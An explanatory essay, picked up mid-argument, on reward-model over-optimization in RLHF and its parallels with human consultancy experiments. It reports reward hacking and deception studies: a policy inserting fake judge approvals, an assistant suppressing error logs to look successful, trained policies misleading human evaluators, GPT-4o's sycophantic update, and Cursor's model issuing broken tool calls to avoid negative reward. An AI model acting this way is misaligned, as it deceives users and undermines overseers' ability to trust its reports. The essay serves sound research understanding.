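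The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times that distance.

Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 147 samples, and falls back to zero when d is 4. For reinforcement learning with a at 1 and b at 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. In both cases, once d passes the point where the gain returns to zero, the policy is worse than the one the developers started with.

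Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exact near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the policy's size mattered less than one might expect.

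Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants mainly to different causes. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, the share of each gain in score that is real is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

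The "true" reward in these experiments was the score of another "gold" model, so the experiments measured reward-model error but not rater error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of rater error, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If the gold model overrated the same answers as the smaller models, the experiment would count those answers as real improvements. The results therefore complement those of human consultancy, which measures only the judge's error.

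### Newer measurements

Later researchers have used larger models, but the reference standard is usually still a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They also proved a limit on how much a policy can gain, assuming that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

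gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term sets the limit. When K is the larger term, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

The peak gains that Aouad and colleagues measured closely followed the predicted square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%, while the divergence the data can support, which grows with log M, would roughly double. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to flip 34% of the labels, which fits the earlier point that raters' random mistakes tend to average out. But they selected or reweighted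 answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the result still needs testing with real reinforcement learning and human ratings.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when a language model grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers trained against a cheap judge and checked the results with one that cost 20 times as much. On ResearchQA, the expensive judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. On HealthBench-Hard, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29% to as much as 44%. The researchers argue that the cheap judge's ordinary bias can't explain this, because a constant bias would shift the curve without bending it downward.

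These results are strong evidence that policies exploit the errors of a fixed judge. They don't show how large those errors are compared with human raters' errors, because none of these experiments measured correctness, human ratings and the reward model's score on the same answers.

### What each judge can do

Human judges in consultancy face far fewer attempts to persuade them than reward models do. Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions in total. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), training used 51,200 sampled answers for dialogue and a million for summarization. If one answer in 10,000 exploits some flaw in the judge, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in 413 tries is about 4%. About five would appear in 51,200 tries and 100 in a million, even if training didn't make them more common.

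The reward model also can't request a missing quotation from the policy or search for a source. It gives an answer the same score every time that answer appears, and its mistakes persist until developers retrain it. A consultancy judge learns the correct answer after each session and can be more careful in the next one. In these respects, a human consultancy understates how easily an RLHF policy can find a weakness in the reward model.

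But a reward model may contain information that its raters lack. Roger argued that it may already contain the correct answer, from pretraining or from the examples developers used to fine-tune it. Suppose raters give a false answer 0.5 because they don't know the subject. A reward model that has learned from other comparisons that raters dislike factual mistakes, and contains the right fact, might give it 0.2. Its departure from the human rating is then −0.3, which cancels more than half of the rater error.

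This advantage is greatest on questions with well-known answers. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model judge could solve most of the school mathematics problems without help. Roger noted that the advantage disappears on questions nobody can yet answer, where people most need help with supervision. It also weakens when raters consistently prefer a falsehood, because their comparisons train the reward model to score the falsehood higher.

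### Fresh ratings, ensembles and KL penalties

Developers can update the reward model with new ratings of the policy's current answers. In the three-output example, C would then appear in more comparisons as it became more common, and raters who disliked it could lower its score.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers cover the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the gain increases by

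b · d · log k

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, two stages would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from about 1.36 to 2.30, assuming that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances add up. Retraining doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimization decreased with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable approach, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

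Huang and colleagues updated part of the reward model during training without collecting new ratings. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input, and they trained it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a dialogue benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0%, and the win rate on a summarization task by 6.3%. These gains suggest that keeping the reward model up to date is useful, but the method can't replace new human judgments, because the update treats whichever answer the reward model already scores highest as the better one.

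An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. If each model's noise is independent and has the same variance as the true reward, then on average half of any gain in a single model's score reflects a gain in true reward. Averaging five models cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises that share to 83%. But if all five learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, averaging leaves that error unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues, in the title of a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

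The KL penalty stops the policy earlier on the same curve. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty raised the reward-model score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still prevent serious damage, as the table for Gans's example shows, but developers need an independent measure of quality to know where to stop.

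These methods mainly address reward-model error. If raters reliably prefer a false answer, collecting more of their ratings gives the reward model more evidence for that answer.

### When another model supplies the judgment

In many consultancy experiments the judge is a language model, which makes the contrast between a human judge and a learned reward model less clear. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts, so its results can reflect both people's mistakes and its own errors in predicting what people would think. Khan and colleagues' model judges were less accurate than their human judges, with or without an advocate, so a model judge's accuracy isn't a good estimate of a person's.

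Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so the policy can't query a fixed scorer thousands of times. But the policy still has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons to answers that nobody rated, so in effect it makes the errors a reward model would have made. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization.

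Developers also use rewards that don't depend on human ratings of each answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe two main alternatives. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model compares the answers, and its biases replace those of the raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known solution. Flattery doesn't affect these checks, but they may miss fabricated reasoning that ends in the right answer, or code that passes the tests without doing the job.

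Rubrics extend automatic grading to open-ended answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the judge's score into true reward, bias and noise, and describes reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true reward stays level or falls. Earlier work cited in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models fooled graders by adding long evaluations of their own answers. Wahi reports a similar problem in a production system, where a revised prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

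Developers can also make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy doesn't optimize against a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training begins.

| Source of reward | Where human error can enter | Where machine error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and a reward model | The ratings | The reward model's predictions |
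| DPO | The ratings | The policy's generalization from them |
| AI rater | The data and instructions behind the AI rater | Each comparison |
| Rubric and model judge | The criteria, if people write them | The judge's reading of each answer |
| Automatic check | The choice of tests or reference answers | Faults in the checking program |

Results from consultancy with human judges apply most directly to the first two rows, where people judge the answers themselves. For an AI rater or a rubric, the better comparison is consultancy with a similar model as the judge, but the consultant must also have been trained against that judge. An automatic check has no close equivalent in consultancy, because if its reference answers are correct, no argument can make a wrong final answer pass.

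### What a perfect reward model would still reward

Suppose developers had unlimited comparisons and a reward model that predicted every rating exactly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF would then favor whatever looks best to raters who see only part of what happened, even where that differs from what is best.

In one example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not it does. But if an installation fails and the error message is missing, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

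Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees a log that shows no failure, and thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, will value it at −3. Hiding a failure therefore scores 2 points higher than showing it, although it is 1 point worse for the user. This incentive disappears only if the rater believes that at least five in six such logs come from hidden failures. The reward model matches the rater's judgment exactly, so the 3-point error in scoring a hidden failure is entirely the rater's.

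Lang and colleagues' theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. It compares the policy that looks best to raters, which RLHF favors, with one that is truly best, when neither is best by the other's standard. The policy that RLHF favors must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that it looks better than the truly best policy and leads raters to overestimate it more. Overjustification means that it reduces how much raters underestimate it, but does a worse job as a result.

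Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both in his interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room while the parents are trying to watch television, so that they notice, is overjustification. Emmons stressed that neither definition requires the AI to understand what people believe. It can learn either behavior by trial and error, as with the reward-driven falsehoods discussed earlier. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned this way to claim success after an error that the user couldn't see.

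The result also applies to DPO, because the problem is in the preferences. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about what they couldn't see, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. Developers could also try to account for what raters believe about the hidden parts. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs learned it in three, once by luck. Real developers don't know those beliefs precisely, and in the software example even perfect knowledge of them wouldn't be enough. Because a successful installation looks the same with or without suppressed error messages, developers can infer only an average value for those two outcomes from the ratings. A reward model could fit every rating and still score success with suppressed messages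 far too high, which would encourage the assistant to suppress them.

We can learn about this kind of error from consultancy, because its judges also see only part of the evidence. In about half of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key passage from a dishonest consultant, despite being able to ask for it. Raters who can't ask are likely to do worse unless they can inspect the work themselves.

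A perfect reward model would therefore remove only the reward-model error, not the rater error. It would also lose the advantage that Roger described, because it would have to give a high score to any false answer that raters would like, even if it could detect that the answer was false.

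## Training experiments and deployed systems: whether what fools the reward model also fools people

When a policy exploits an error in its reward model, its answers may be so odd that any reader can see something is wrong, and the developers can reject the policy. But if the answers convince people too, they may not notice anything wrong, and the policy has learned to do much of what a dishonest consultant does. To find out which happens, researchers have to train a policy against one judge and then show its answers to another.

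### Training a consultant to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant that had to defend whichever answer it was given, and it became more persuasive. On 433 test questions, the judge sided with it 36% of the time before preference training and about 50% afterward, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters trained in much the same way also won more often, and their judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

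Unchanged accuracy can hide a large change in what the judge accepts. Given the consultant's win rate and the judge's accuracy, we can work out how often the judge approved true and false answers. The judge's accuracy averaged 68% across the training checkpoints. If it was 68% at both the start and the end, the approval rates were as follows:

| | True answers approved | False answers approved |
|---|---|---|
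| Before preference training | 54% | 18% |
| After preference training | 68% | 32% |

The false approval rate nearly doubled, but approval of true answers rose by the same 14 points, so a policy that could choose its answer would have had about the same incentive to tell the truth as before training. The odds ratio fell slightly, from 5.3 to 4.5, whereas Roger had predicted that optimization would widen the gap in log odds. A two-point gain in accuracy would have kept the ratio level.

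By the end of training, the consultant used 70% fewer quotations (a trend the researchers call barely significant), and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first, so it didn't win by giving the judge more evidence. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. A consultant can repeat itself just as easily when its answer is false, so repetition can win votes without helping the judge find the truth.

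Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. Across training checkpoints, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so the results under one judge account for about a quarter of the variation under the other. Much of what the consultant learned apparently worked only on the judge it trained against.

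The implications for people are less clear, because no people judged the trained consultant's speeches. The original judge had learned from human verdicts and GPT-4o hadn't, so some of the tactics that failed on GPT-4o might still have worked on a human reader.

### What a second answer adds

A consultancy judge hears the case for one answer, whereas an RLHF rater usually compares at least two. Arnesen and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving their judge progressively more to work with:

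| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, seen together | 75% |
| A debate between the two sides | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate come from having a case for each answer. Averaging the separate verdicts helps partly because it cancels out a judge's general tendency to trust or distrust consultants. If the judge gives one answer's consultant a 0.8 probability of being right and the other's 0.6, both cases look convincing alone, but the average still favors the first answer. Seeing the two cases together adds another 3 points.

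The debaters' replies to each other seem to have added little, because one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference when a critic assessed a model's own solution. The critic's independent opinion did help, cutting the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points in three of five pairs of models. Adding the critic had no effect in the other two pairs, where it was about as good as the judge at recognizing errors.

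These results suggest that one-sided consultancy understates how well raters do when they compare a true answer with a false one. But raters make that kind of comparison least often, because two answers from the same policy are usually both right or both wrong.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge compared two of the policy's solutions, and the one it chose earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster in this version than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one.

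This is less surprising given how often both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose the policy is right 70% of the time and its two attempts are independent. Both are right in 49% of comparisons and both are wrong in 9%, so in 58% the judge has to choose based on something other than whether the final answer is correct. When both are wrong, even a perfect judge has to give one of them full marks, whereas a judge assessing them separately could reject both. The researchers also concluded that their judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness.

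This was a preliminary experiment with a model judge, so the result may not hold for human raters. It doesn't conflict with the 75% accuracy in the table, since Arnesen and colleagues always gave the judge one true and one false answer and didn't train the consultant on the judge's verdicts on those pairs. Side-by-side ratings help people find the truth when one answer is true and the other is false. If both are true or both are false, the policy learns about style from the ratings.

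### Training a policy that chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues' main one-sided experiment amounts to open consultancy in which the policy is actually trained. The policy solved each problem itself, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that went in its favor. Accuracy on new problems reached about 73%, then fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising.

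The policy had learned some crude tricks, such as adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or an absent opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60% complete. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

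A person would probably be suspicious of a mathematics solution containing a statement that it had been approved. If so, this exploit is a reward-model error in the sense of the previous section, and human raters who saw it could correct it. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no human judges. Skipped steps and a confident tone seem more likely to fool people too.

Being able to choose its answer pushed the policy toward the truth for a while. In another run, Kenton and colleagues told the policy to give wrong final answers. At first it complied, sometimes openly writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With the standard judge, training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win, an option that a consultant with an assigned answer doesn't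 have.

Kenton and colleagues also found that persuasion carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policies trained on correct answers lost much more of their reward on new problems than the policies trained to convince the judge did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while the mathematics changes. If this is true of reward models generally, a policy could learn a trick on a small group of prompts and use it on many others.

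### People judging a trained policy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies against automatic rewards and then had people judge the policies' answers. The policies chose their own answers, and nobody prompted them to deceive. The researchers compared correctness with human approval to see whether errors that raised the reward also persuaded people.

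The experiments used three setups. In two, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers. One of these used a reward model trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. In the third setup, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own, averaging 2.4 per program.

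For 250 questions in each setup, evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which policy had produced them. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
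|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from task verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained policies' outputs, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The increases in those rates therefore can't be due to the trained policy making its mistakes on harder questions, a problem that complicated the earlier comparison of open and assigned consultancy.

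In the first setup, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin flip. The policy was right about half the time, so an error rate of 58.5% means they approved wrong answers about 17 points more often than right ones. Before training, they had approved wrong answers about 14 points less often than right ones. The right and wrong answers were to different questions, so this doesn't prove that i exceeded c on any particular question. But it suggests that human ratings of this policy's answers would have been a bad guide to the truth.

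Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the trained policies than the original ones. This wasn't simply because they were less careful, since evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). The programming evidence is weaker than the large changes suggest, because with only ten evaluators the increase in error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

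Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies gave correct answers more often, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, their explanations were often unconvincing because nothing in training rewarded good explanations. Wrong answers had therefore become more convincing because of the imperfect rewards, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

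The programming results show how an exploit that fools an automatic reward can also fool people. Students wrote tests much like the simple ones used to compute the reward, so a program that passed those was likely to pass the students' tests too. One incorrect program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained policy's incorrect programs were also more complicated in structure, so evaluators relied more on testing and less on reading the code. On the reading task, the trained policy invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often.

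In their shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues also found that ratings rose and answers became less reliable after RLHF. More than 80% of answers earned the highest rating, but unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common.

A probe that reads a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. In their last experiment, Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own policies, and it did little better than chance. The activations of a consultant told to lie may likewise be a poor guide to those of a policy that has merely learned what raters approve.

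### The dispute over the missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since raised serious criticisms of the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code, reran part of the training, and found that their retrained policies almost always gave the same letter, A or B, as the answer. The published checkpoint from before reinforcement learning did the same, answering B 88.5% of the time.

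They traced the problem to missing information. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the policy usually couldn't work it out. The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, and therefore couldn't check the answer.

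Chandna and colleagues reran the setup that used Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%.

Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford training on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long document, and pointed out that the judges in earlier consultancy and debate experiments hadn't seen the story either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentioned these limits, and that the earlier judges had other help assessing arguments.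 In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, for example, the interface marked genuine quotations, and judges could ask questions.

The two missing pieces of information affect the comparison with consultancy differently. A reward model without the story is much like a consultancy judge, in that it receives a question, two possible answers and one advocate's argument, and has to estimate whether the hidden text supports that argument. Chandna and colleagues consider the missing story a fault in the RLHF setup, but the consultancy experiments withhold the text deliberately.

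Truncating the policy's copy of the story is harder to justify on these grounds, because a consultant can read the whole story and is supposed to know more than the judge. In the original reading experiments, the advocate often knew no more than the reward model, so training had little knowledge to draw out and could mainly improve the argument. Few developers would choose to train a policy this way.

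The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of reward model is typical. In training like InstructGPT's, the reward model receives the whole prompt, so it can compare an answer with a document the user pasted in. Unless developers give it tools or records, it can't check whether a cited study exists, or whether software described as tested really works. For claims like these, it has much the same problem as a consultancy judge. Wen and colleagues' results are more relevant to such claims than to questions about a text in the prompt.

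Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see how much it contributed. They kept the newer model and the other improvements but again shortened the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement to 72%. But accuracy no longer fell during training, so the missing text alone can't explain the decline in their reproduction of the original setup. Some of that decline must come from the older model or from answering without reasoning first, which they didn't test separately.

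Their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises, but Wen and colleagues' claim can be true even if accuracy doesn't fall. If a policy's accuracy stays near chance while its arguments become more persuasive, people will approve more wrong answers, and the ablation doesn't rule this out.

The rerun also doesn't settle whether the corrected policy misleads people, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people approve rose to 70%, as in the original experiment. The corrected policy gets 28% of its answers wrong, so people would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers. The original trained policy was wrong about half of the time, so they would approve about 35. Better accuracy would reduce the harm considerably, but the remaining mistakes would still be hard to catch.

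The criticism is weaker for the programming setup. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators. They didn't rerun this setup, but they would be surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward also came from running the programs, so it didn't depend on a reward model that lacked the necessary text. The programming setup is now the better evidence that exploiting a reward can also mislead people, although it rests on ten evaluators and a reward the researchers built to resemble those evaluators.

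### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A deployed chatbot provides evidence on a much larger scale, but with less control. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

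The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

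An invented example shows how a moderate change in the weights could have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 lower on user feedback. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer leads overall by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and at 50% it leads by 0.10. With β at 0.05, a policy that starts out giving the honest answer 90% of the time would end up giving it 99% of the time at a weight of 20%, 86% at 40% and 55% at 50%.

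OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behavioral problems as possible reasons to block one.

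The behavior that earned higher rewards in training therefore also pleased users in testing. This isn't very surprising, since users' ratings contributed to the reward. But some testers noticed a problem before release, and OpenAI recognized it within days. A user who sees one supportive answer may be glad of it, but someone who reads many conversations can see that the support doesn't depend on what the user says.

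This case is limited evidence about RLHF in general. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of user ratings. It also said the older reward signal had been restraining sycophancy. The failure came from changing a mixture of rewards that had worked better before, so it doesn't show that training on human preferences always leads to the same result.

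### What users reward

Later data suggest that this preference for agreement isn't confined to one product. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that didn't reflect the user's values. The most common severe cases, in which the user could form distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

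In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users praised answers that confirmed elaborate conspiracy theories. Others sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it almost immediately. A rating given at the end of an answer can't reflect later regret. Most users who acted on distorted beliefs expressed no regret and still voiced those beliefs.

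Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential for harm. This is some evidence that a reward model and users can share a weakness, in which case a policy that exploits it in one will also appeal to the other.

The study measures potential harm, mostly without knowing what users did next. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers acknowledge that the higher ratings may reflect users' real wish to hand over decisions. The results are a reason not to treat users' approval as a measure of what is good for them, but they don't show that training on these ratings caused the behavior.

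Developers can also reward what users do instead of what they say they like. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on data from real use and can release a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Keeping the code is a better sign of quality than liking the answer, because the user has had a chance to run the code.

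Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken tool calls (requests to run a program or edit a file), and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Neither tactic needs to convince the user of anything false. A user can see that a request failed, even if the measurement doesn't count the failure. Some reward hacking in deployed systems therefore has little in common with consultancy, because it depends on gaps in the data rather than on persuasion.

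### Raters, users and consultancy judges

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has made production models mislead people, but they distinguish this from standard RLHF, which they describe as optimizing for feedback from paid annotators. The distinction is important, but many datasets blur it. Chatbot Arena's voters, for example, are users who compare two answers to their own questions, and one of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on these votes.

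| | Paid rater | User giving a thumbs-up | Consultancy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose question is it? | Usually someone else's | The user's own | The experimenters' |
| What is there to compare? | Usually two or more answers | Usually one answer | One case for one of two answers |
| What is the person asked to reward? | Whatever the guidelines specify | Whatever the user likes | The correct answer |
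| Can the person ask questions? | Usually not | Yes | Yes, in the 2023 protocol |
| What does the policy or consultant know about the person? | Usually little | The conversation, and sometimes earlier ones | What the judge writes |
| Does the person learn the truth? | Rarely | Sometimes, after giving the rating | Yes, after each session |

Paid raters usually have no personal reason to want a particular answer, and developers can tell them to check facts or penalize flattery. Users are easier to flatter because the answer is often about them. The policy can also adapt to what a user has revealed, as it did with vulnerable simulated users in experiments by Williams and colleagues. But users often know their own circumstances better than a rater would, and they can find out whether the advice worked. Developers lose much of this information if they record only a quick rating.

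Zhang, Foster and Sedoc argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) that when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, the interaction has the structure of consultancy. They are right about the roles. The user hears from one advocate, which may know more than the user does, and can question it before deciding. In these respects, the user resembles a consultancy judge more closely than a paid rater does.

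But the same structure doesn't imply the same error rate. Zhang and colleagues note that the experiments assigned the wrong answer half of the time. An assistant normally chooses its own answer and is right more often than that, and many users want a draft or a plan instead of a verdict on a claim. Open consultancy is therefore closer to users' situation than assigned consultancy is. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants accepted 62% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers. This may be the best available figure for users, since those participants knew the AI was usually right. It is only a rough guide, because it comes from a few hard questions and an old model.

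A user's decision has no effect on training unless developers collect it. Someone who believes a false answer about a medicine may be harmed, but the policy doesn't learn from the mistake. If the person also clicks thumbs-up and the developers use the click as a reward, the policy learns to give more answers of that kind. Training on user approval is the closest counterpart to consultancy in deployed systems, because the person the model has to convince also provides its reward.

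Zhang and colleagues propose a safeguard that makes acceptance depend on checks instead of on how convincing the model sounds. The user keeps the claim fixed, asks for checkable details, and accepts the claim only after enough checks have succeeded. If any check fails, the user rejects the claim. This works only if there is a known limit on how often each check would pass a false claim, whatever the model says.

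Suppose a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, including the chance that the user makes a mistake. Requiring five successful checks reduces the chance of accepting it to at most about 3%. But if a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all five only about 77% of the time. Requiring more checks therefore rejects more false claims but also more true ones.

Some tasks provide such limits. A user checking that a conference schedule has no conflicts can pick one of its requirements at random. If there are 20 requirements and at least one conflict, the check will find a problem at least 5% of the time. This is a weak test, so checking all 20 would be better if the user has time. For advice about a relationship or a summary of a disputed subject, there may be no such test. Zhang and colleagues tried a related procedure only with language models in both roles,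 so we don't yet know how reliably people would do the checks.
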